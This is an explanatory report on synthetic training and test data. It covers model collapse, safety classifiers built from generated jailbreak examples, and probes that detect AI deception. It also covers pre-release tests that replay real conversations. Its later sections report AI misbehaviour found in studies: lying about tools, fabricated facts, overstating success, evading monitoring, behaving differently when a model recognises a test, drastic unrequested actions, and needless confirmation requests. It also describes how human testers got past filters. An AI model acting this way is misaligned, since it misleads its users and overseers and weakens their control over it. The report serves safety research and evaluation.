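The average loss of language models usually falls predictably as the amount of training data grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Dohmatob and colleagues studied how a missing tail changes this pattern. In their simplest model, the world consists of facts, and the i-th most common fact has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A learner answers a question about a fact correctly if that fact appeared at least once in its training data. With T real examples, the share of questions it gets wrong is roughly proportional to T^(−(1 − 1/β)).

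If the training data come from a generator that knows only the k most common facts, the error is instead roughly proportional to

T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1)).

Adding data reduces the first term but not the second. Once T passes about k^β, extra synthetic examples barely reduce the error. If β is 1.5 and the generator's output covers 1,000 facts, this happens at around 32,000 examples. The learner then answers about 97.6 per cent of questions correctly, and all its remaining errors are about facts missing from its training data.

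Real data help, but perhaps only after a long delay. If a proportion π of the training examples are real, the error stays near its plateau until the total number of examples, T, reaches about k^β/π. After that, the error falls as if the learner had only the πT real examples, so the synthetic data neither help nor prevent it from learning the rare facts. In the same example as before, with 2 per cent real data, the plateau lasts until about 1.6 million training examples.

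A developer can also add real examples from the missing tail. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that this restores the scaling law if the added data begin almost exactly where the generator's coverage ends. Data that begin further out can still help safety work, although they call such data worthless. If the generator covers the 1,000 most common facts and the developer supplies everything beyond the 2,000th, the gap still produces errors, but the lowest possible error falls from 2.4 to 0.7 per cent. The added facts may also be the ones that matter most.

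They tested these ideas on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model received the first 96 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 32, with top-p and temperature both set to 0.9. Models trained on this text benefited less from extra data than models trained on the real passages, and the second generation's text was much less useful than the first's. Mixing in 2 per cent of the original data at each stage greatly reduced the damage. The test measured average loss, so the results support the predicted scaling law but don't show which facts the models had lost.

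*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible result with a different statistical model. Collapse is unavoidable when training uses only synthetic data, but mixing in real data can eventually prevent it if the amount of synthetic data stays below a certain limit.

### Fresh text and filters

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measures rare content directly. Le trained series of simple models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model predicted a word from the two before it, and each corpus had 30,000 tokens. Le defined rare words as those outside the 1,000 most common and counted how many of those in the first corpus remained after 12 generations. The last column shows perplexity as a multiple of its starting value.

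| Training data | Rare-word coverage | Perplexity, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh real text | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh real text | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh real text | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| All earlier data kept | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| Synthetic, filtered by a reference model | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| Synthetic, filtered to favour rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 |

Training with 50 per cent fresh text gave the same perplexity as keeping all earlier data, but it lost 14 per cent of rare-word coverage, while keeping all earlier data lost none. By definition, coverage cannot fall when all earlier data is kept, because the training data still contains every word in the first corpus, whether or not the model uses it.

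Random sampling explained nearly all the loss in the simple models. Le predicted the coverage by drawing words at random according to their frequency in the previous corpus, and the predictions were within 0.03 of the measured coverage at every generation. But after ten generations of purely synthetic training, a series based on OPT-125m still had 59 per cent of its rare-word coverage, compared with a prediction of 33 per cent. Each generation started again from the same pretrained model, which had probably learned many of the words elsewhere. Experiments that restart from a pretrained model may therefore underestimate what a series of models trained from scratch would lose.

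Le also tested the models themselves, using summaries of research papers written after OPT's original training. With 30 per cent fresh text in each generation, the loss on rare words was 0.48 higher than in models trained entirely on fresh text, compared with 0.21 higher for common words, so the models gave the correct rare word about 38 per cent less probability and the correct common word about 19 per cent less. The gap stopped growing but did not close. When each model instead continued training from the previous model's weights, the extra loss on rare words reached 0.83 and was still rising.

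Filters can make the problem worse. Developers often discard generated text that another model considers unlikely, because unlikely text contains more errors. In Le's test with OPT, rare-word coverage fell to 5 per cent when only the most likely half of the generated text was kept, compared with 57 per cent for a random half. A filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them in the simple models, but it also kept the errors around them, and perplexity rose faster than without a filter. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that automatic filters may also remove genuine writing in uncommon languages or dialects.

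A verifier checks whether text is correct, not whether it is typical, for example by running a generated program or checking a proof. Le did not test verifiers but cites studies in which they prevented collapse, and notes that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level. A verifier also can't supply cases that the generator never produces. If it is less reliable on unusual cases, its errors compound over generations. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of correct ordinary answers but only 50 per cent of correct unusual ones. After five generations of filtering, the ratio of unusual to ordinary answers would fall to about 5 per cent of its original value.

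### What accumulation protects

If a developer keeps the real data, a rare document stays in the collection, but its share can still fall. Suppose each model learns the 1 per cent token's share of the accumulated data exactly, as in the earlier example, and then generates a new corpus at a temperature of 0.7. After nine generated corpora, each the same size as the real one, the token's share falls from 1 per cent to 0.13 per cent. Accumulation helps a great deal, because the token would have practically disappeared if each corpus had replaced the last. But a model trained on this collection still gives the token less than a seventh of its real probability, and the average loss at that choice rises by only about 0.01.

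A very rare document may also be left out entirely if the developer trains on only part of the collection. Suppose one real document describes a dangerous fault and none of the nine generated corpora mentions it. If the developer draws a training set of the original size at random from all ten corpora, the document has a 90 per cent chance of being left out. Schaeffer and colleagues think this kind of sampling may be more realistic than training on everything. Average loss appears to stabilise under it, although they know of no proof that it does.

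The evidence for accumulation is therefore much stronger for average performance than for rare content. Accumulation preserves the chance to learn about rare events, since the developer can go back to the real documents and give them more weight. But it does not ensure that the next model learns the right frequency for these events or ever writes about them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues could test much of this for language models by repeating their experiment with a few hundred rare facts planted in the original stories and measuring, at each generation, the loss on those facts and how often the model produces them unprompted.

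## Safety classifiers trained on generated examples

A safety classifier is a model that reads the messages between a user and a chatbot, or the actions of an AI agent, and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. Developers use these classifiers to block messages when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To train one, a developer needs many harmful messages and many harmless ones that resemble them. But requests for help with a chemical weapon, for example, are very rare, and the few on file are sensitive because a realistic example of a harmful answer is itself dangerous. People who make such requests also change how they ask once a classifier starts blocking them.

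Developers therefore use language models to write the examples. The pipeline behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available filter, produced 1,259,451 prompts from written rules. About 35 per cent are harmful, 48 per cent are harmless but close to a forbidden category, and 17 per cent are ordinary. Labelled examples are also scarce in other fields. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system for sorting legal communications that learned mostly from synthetic text, partly because some real communications are protected.

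### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much of its method. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The paper's example for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

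A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model discards any refusals. To add variety, a program translates the examples into other languages, rewords them, and combines them with known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. A model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones. Sharma and colleagues added harmless messages collected from contractors, so the training data were not entirely synthetic.

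They used these data to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. The second works while the chatbot is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and training reduces

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σ (logarithmic loss of the estimate after each token).

The first term makes the classifier keep predicting text like an ordinary language model, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. The second term rewards the classifier for predicting early whether a reply will be harmful. A filter can't undo stopping a reply, so over the course of training Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each estimate with the highest estimate up to that point in the reply.

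Finally, they chose the two thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that blocked the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on wrong refusals. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

### Generated attempts and human testers

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had kept out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 per cent of them by itself and more than 95 per cent with the classifiers. The random error on the second figure is about 0.6 percentage points either way. On 5,000 real conversations with Claude users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

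The refusal figure is the more trustworthy of the two because it comes from the people who would use the filter. But it is an average over all users, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. If 50 of the 5,000 conversations were about chemistry and the filter wrongly refused 10 of them, the overall rate would rise by only 0.2 points, but a chemistry teacher would have a fifth of their questions blocked.

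The 95 per cent figure has a narrower basis than the number of attempts suggests, because all 5,681 used the same ten questions. If the filter missed a tenth of harmful topics, ten questions chosen at random would include none of those topics 35 per cent of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. They had ten target questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with half the detail an unrestricted model would give, though nine contained more than six such answers. The easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four, so a filter's measured success depends heavily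 on which questions are chosen.

However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless in practice. The 95 per cent score came from an updated, usable version that human testers had not attacked. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), makes this distinction and says the updated version had "similar robustness on synthetic evaluations".

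Sharma and colleagues partly filled this gap by replaying a random tenth of the human testers' queries. The queries succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against a model with only its ordinary safety training, and 0.5 per cent of the time against the prototype. Even fewer succeeded against a version that used the improved method, which refused about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic. This is good evidence that generated examples taught the filter to recognise attempts written by people. But the testers had aimed those attempts at the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the new version.

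### Human tests of the successor

In the next round, people attacked filters that were practical to use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a previous-generation system with three newer ones that judge each reply together with the request. The newest screens all traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the chatbot computes while processing text (its activations), and sends about 5.5 per cent on to a second classifier. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

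| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The last-generation system was trained on synthetic data made with the 2025 method. In the 2025 generated test, no single technique got answers to all ten questions. When people attacked the last-generation system, four of the 13 vulnerabilities they found yielded answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level, after an average of 27 hours' work. The two systems were not identical and the questions differed, so these results don't measure exactly how much the generated test overstated the filter's strength, but they do show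 that passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a filter will withstand a determined attacker.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in about 1,736 hours of testing. The improvement is less certain than the rates suggest, because the counts are small. If the 14 vulnerabilities in the first and last rows had been spread at random across the queries to those two systems, the newest would have had one or none about 15 per cent of the time. The result also depends on who does the testing. Testers in the paid programme found no attack that got the third system in the table to answer all the questions in near-full detail, but outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

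### Blind spots that training and test share

Suppose a generator can produce a share c of the harmful requests that people actually make. The filter blocks a share a of these and a share b of the rest. In use it blocks

c · a + (1 − c) · b.

A test set from the same generator contains only requests of the first kind, so it measures only a. If c is 80 per cent, a is 95 per cent and b is 30 per cent, the test score is 95 per cent, but the filter blocks only 82 per cent of real harmful requests. As with the self-driving car that had two types of failure, more generated tests would make the estimate of 95 per cent more precise but would not bring it closer to 82 per cent.

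A category can be missing because the people who wrote the rules did not think of it, or because the language model tends to favour typical answers and rarely writes such text. The generator can also get the labels wrong. If it labels a dangerous procedure as harmless, the filter learns the same mistake, and the test counts it as correct.

The filter may also learn the generator's habits instead of the difference between harmful and harmless. If generated harmful prompts tend to be longer, for example, a classifier can score well by measuring length, but this will fail on messages from people. *Narrow Decision Models* includes a check for such shortcuts. A second classifier uses only surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, and must not predict the labels better than chance. *Narrow Decision Models* also plants shortcuts to make sure the check can detect them. The check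 helps guard against accidental clues, but it can't reveal a missing category.

Careful splitting of the data has the same limit. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps each group of connected records entirely in either the training or the test set, which should prevent the kind of leakage that probably affected the flight study. But all 10,451 test prompts come from the same rules and pipeline as the training prompts. Sharma and colleagues used a stricter split that held out whole techniques, so their test measured how the filter handles some unfamiliar attempts.

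A blind spot is more serious in a safety filter than in a weather or traffic model, because people can search for gaps in the filter and tell others where they are. As they do, the share of attempts that the generator would have covered falls. In the example above, the unchanged filter would eventually block only 30 per cent of attempts.

A more informative fixed test uses attempts written by people. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, using only testers whose exchanges were never used in training. This matters because one person's attempts are likely to resemble each other. Their best probe let about 1.4 per cent of the attempts succeed, at a threshold that refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat conversations.

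The same experiments suggest that missing data explain only part of a filter's errors. The probe and the separate classifiers learned from the same distribution of examples, but the classifiers' predictions agreed more with each other than with the probe's. Combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attempts than either did alone, so a second type of filter can catch some of what the first one misses. The probe did not improve when trained on more than about a quarter of the data. Its remaining errors may have involved cases the data didn't cover, or a linear probe may be too simple to benefit from more examples.

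### Detectors of deception

Real examples are even harder to collect when the aim is to catch an AI model lying, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else. In November 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI released *SynthDeception*, a fully synthetic dataset of scenarios in several domains in which a model acts as an agent. FAR.AI trained probes on the dataset and tested how well they detect deception and sabotage. It also tested probes trained on an earlier dataset, FIBS, on the *SynthDeception* scenarios with models of increasing size. The second test uses different datasets for training and testing, although the same organisation made both.

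In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe how they assembled the earlier dataset's 163,016 transcripts. About three-quarters start from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The transcript shows whether the first answer was true, and therefore whether the reply is a lie. Exactly half of the transcripts are labelled as containing a lie, and the researchers estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong. They describe the dataset as largely artificial, a weakness that the more realistic scenarios in *SynthDeception* may help to address.

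The FIBS probes did well on data from other sources. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated computer tasks, the researchers told an agent to pursue a hidden task alongside its official one. The probes scored a step towards the hidden task higher than an ordinary step 98.7 per cent of the time in SHADE-Arena and 98.0 per cent in BashArena. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best language-model monitors that saw only the agent's actions reached 97.7 and 97.6 per cent. These results are more convincing than a score on held-out FIBS transcripts would be, but the agents were still following instructions in artificial settings. A model that detects that such a setting is a test may also behave differently in real use.

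Detection generally improves with model size, at least for lies that researchers prompt a model to tell. The FIBS probes worked better on larger models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. But on 13 models they had trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse.

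The fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because they had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Their test therefore favoured beliefs that such a detector could find, which is another way for a test to underrepresent the cases a detector misses.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their own probes work very well in the hidden-goal setting where the earlier ones failed, so the weakness is not inherent in probes. Their broader dataset, their more flexible probes, or both may have helped. Variety in the training data does seem to matter, since Kretschmar and colleagues' *Liars' Bench* (2025) found that detectors trained on one kind of lie fail to generalise to others, as Anthropic notes on its alignment blog.

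A larger model does not remove this dependence. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to decide which answers trusted reviewers should check during training. Undetected deception fell from 34 per cent with a 1-billion-parameter model to 14 per cent with a 405-billion-parameter model. But the method was unreliable when the detector's training data differed in kind from the answers it had to judge.

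A balanced dataset also hides how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2 per cent, and of evading monitoring in another 2 per cent or so. In one of the hidden-goal tests, a FIBS probe caught 94 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest denials. If half of all statements were lies, 97 per cent of the alarms from a detector with those rates would be correct. If 2 per cent were lies, only 39 per cent of alarms would be correct, and if 1 in 10,000 were, about 1 alarm in 320 would be. The usual score, which compares a random bad case with a random good one, would be the same in all three situations.

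### Covering requests nobody has recorded

The strongest argument for generated examples is that a developer can prepare for a danger before anyone has recorded it. A developer who relies on real requests can't train a filter on a new kind of dangerous request until someone makes one, and that first request may already do harm. With a constitution, the developer adds a rule and generates examples of what it forbids. Sharma and colleagues switched from rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to a separate set about chemical weapons, and trained new classifiers to match. They also say that generated data let them respond quickly to weaknesses they noticed during development, without collecting new examples by hand.

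Written rules also make some blind spots easier to find. A chemist can read the list of forbidden categories and notice that one is missing, which is much harder to do by inspecting a million prompts. Developers can use the same rules to generate thousands of harmless questions close to the boundary and train the filter to let them through.

Human examples have gaps too, so they cannot completely replace generated ones. People who joined Anthropic's paid programme may think differently from people who want to cause harm. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that training a model to resist attacks that had succeeded did not reliably protect it in other settings. Generated variations of each human example can help a filter learn more than the example's exact wording.

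But quick repairs can make the generated test misleading. When a person finds a gap, the developer can generate thousands of variations, train the filter on most of them, and show that it blocks the rest. The test score improves even if a slightly different approach would still get through. People have to attack the repaired filter to find out whether one would, and a single round of attacks on the newest system took more than 1,700 hours.

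## Testing a chat assistant with generated prompts and with replayed conversations

Because a filter can only block messages, a developer also needs to know how a chat assistant itself behaves before releasing it, for example whether it encourages delusions or claims to have finished work it never did. Researchers can write tests by hand, but this is slow, and a published test can end up in a later model's training data. Developers now often have one language model write the tests for another. A newer method replays the openings of real conversations and has the new model write the next reply.

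### How one model tests another

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open tool of the same name from Anthropic. The researcher gives the tool a description of a behaviour and, if available, some example conversations. The behaviours tested include delusional sycophancy, in which an assistant encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. A language model first works out how the behaviour could arise and what would count as an instance. It then writes scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, such as one in which a user believes they can talk to their pet by telepathy. Each scenario describes the user, the assistant's instructions and the setting.

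In the third stage, a model acts out the scenario with the assistant under test, which researchers call the target. The model writes the user's messages and simulates the response to any tool the target calls, such as a file search. The conversation stops when it reaches a set length or the target shows the behaviour. A judge model then scores the behaviour in the transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. Designing and generating these tests took only a few days.

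Petri, a related tool from Anthropic, searches more widely. An auditor model receives a short instruction, called a seed, and explores how the target reacts, going back to try a different approach if needed. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has now integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

### Checking the scores

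Nobody knows how often a real assistant encourages delusions, so Bloom's rate cannot be checked against the true one. Gupta and colleagues checked the tool in two other ways. First, they scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95 per cent interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

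For the second check, they instructed a model to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users or becoming increasingly cheerful. They hid the instruction from the models that ran and judged the tests. In nine cases, Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one after 50 conversations with each. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

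These checks are good evidence that Bloom can detect common behaviour, but not that it can measure rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations would almost certainly look normal in 50, and the judge's errors would hide such a low rate in a larger test. Even if all 40 hand-scored transcripts had been harmless and the judge had cleared every one, it could still raise false alarms in up to 7.5 per cent of conversations, by the rule of three.

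A more basic problem is that the elicitation rate depends on the scenarios. If scenario s makes up a share q(s) of the tests and a share p(s) of real conversations, and the target misbehaves in it with probability h(s), then

elicitation rate = Σ q(s) · h(s), and real rate = Σ p(s) · h(s).

Suppose an assistant encourages delusions in 40 per cent of conversations with deluded users and in no others. If every test conversation features a deluded user, the elicitation rate is 40 per cent. If only 1 in 5,000 real conversations features one, the real rate is 8 in 100,000. Importance sampling could correct for the difference if the tester knew how likely each conversation was in real use (p) and in the test (q), but nobody knows both for generated conversations, or for scenes from a driving world model.

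The choice of generator also changes the result. When Gupta and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of Claude Opus 4.1 to run the conversations, the gap between the increasingly cheerful model and the ordinary one shrank from about 6 points to 1. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds. But comparisons can also be unstable. In Bloom's tests of whether models favour themselves when judging, the ranking of four Claude models changed considerably depending on how much the testing model reasoned, though Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

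### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes its scenarios from real use, so that q is close to p. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
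2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Use a grading model to count each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, someone may have spent ten messages planning a holiday with the old model. The new model receives that history and answers the eleventh message. The simulation stops after that reply, so it doesn't include how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

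Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and made three forecasts, each from one release to the next. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 for forbidden or harmful content and 9 for conduct such as lying about tools. They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to that part of ChatGPT's traffic. A failure that occurs only when a user uploads a document would be missing from both the forecast and the later check.

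Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's errors. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 5 of 100,000 turns and the grader wrongly flags another 20. The forecast and the later measurement will both be around 25 per 100,000, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is a fifth of that.

### What the forecasts got right

In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, did so in 7. The 13 cases come from all three forecasts and cover seven of the nine kinds of forbidden content on which the two methods can be compared.

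OpenAI takes the Challenging Prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so they are not synthetic. The result therefore supports using a representative sample of real conversations over a deliberately difficult one, but it does not show how replays would compare with tests generated by Bloom or Petri.

Two categories account for all five cases of the difference. Three of the five concern extremism, where the Challenging Prompts recorded a failure rate of 0.0 per cent for every model and so predicted no direction. In the other two, help with violent wrongdoing became rarer, while the Challenging Prompts predicted an increase. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 9.

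The replays also predict rates directly. Across 60 combinations of category and forecast, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some categories are always hundreds of times more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both methods.

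### Where the forecasts failed

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
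| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools (first row) became three times as common, and the replays predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents the result as a search. The replays predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. By comparison, the largest error from assuming that rates would not change was about a factor of 5.

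All five forecasts that missed by a factor of two or more were too low. No overestimate exceeded the actual rate by more than about half. A developer who relied on these forecasts would therefore have been more likely to release a model with an unexpected problem than to delay one unnecessarily.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that replays would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates. They scored each forecast with the logarithmic loss. The replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, the replays would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. The replays did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

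Like other average losses, this score gives rare events little weight. The poor forecast for fabricated facts affected the total about 70 times as much as the forecast for extremism. Three categories (fabricated facts, calculator hacking and lying about tools) largely determined the result, so the test is weak evidence either way about the rarer categories.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. The published results use the later forecasts. The first forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against unchanged rates and p = 0.13 against rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts).

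The later forecasts beat the Challenging Prompts with p = 0.047. The same test had given p = 0.006 before the researchers made corrections. Because they made those corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can fail because the conversations change or because the simulation differs from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

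r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket measures the effect of using older conversations. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This implies that the environment alone made calculator hacking at least eight times too rare.

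This is encouraging because OpenAI can improve a simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The researchers suspect that most of the error arose because the replays generated text with different software than ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this, but the paper includes no new ChatGPT forecast to show that the fix works. They also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, so using only the most recent conversations might reduce the remaining error.

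Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the files and services those calls depend on have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tool responses, as Bloom does, but gave it much more information. The simulating model could see the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them.

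The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent. They gave a separate model the real and simulated endings of each session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of it, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

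The original session helps most when the new model acts much as the old one did, because the simulator can then repeat the real tool responses. When the new model does something different, the simulator has to make up more of them. A rare and dangerous action is likely to be something the old model didn't do. If the simulator handled 1 session in 1,000 badly, the 49.5 per cent figure would hardly change.

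### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how its overseers will judge it.

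| Source of conversations | Classified as a test (%) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0.000 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0.000 | 1.46 |

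Replays were very close to real use on the first measure and much closer than the alignment tests on the other two. The standard tests are easy to recognise because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but these clues need not affect behaviour. Almost all the cases of suspicion behind the 26.8 per cent came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and 8 of the 15 scheming tests produced none.

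The averages for replays mostly describe ordinary conversations, so they can't rule out that the model suspects a test in rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 users asked for something dangerous and the model suspected a test every time, this would add only 0.01 percentage points to the second column.

Generated tests can be made more realistic, but they started from a low level. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed each target model a Petri transcript next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. The targets chose the Petri transcript only 1 to 14 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then had the auditor write four versions of each message, revise them using criticism from a copy of the target, and send the version that seemed most realistic. This raised the range to 6 to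 26 per cent.

Greater realism also changed which misbehaviour appeared. In ordinary Petri tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The scenarios that provoked this combined clear evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no person to turn to. The realistic tests never combined all three, and the behaviour was less common in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the more obvious harmful requests in ordinary tests, but in the realistic tests it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore exaggerate some problems and miss others.

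Making a test more realistic does not always change its result. Anthropic reports that giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the share of transcripts chosen as real from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate at which the target cheated on its tasks did not change significantly. Making a test more natural can also weaken it. In tests by Petri's developers, some models did not detect opportunities to misbehave when these came later in the conversation and among more mundane material.

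### Replays without private data

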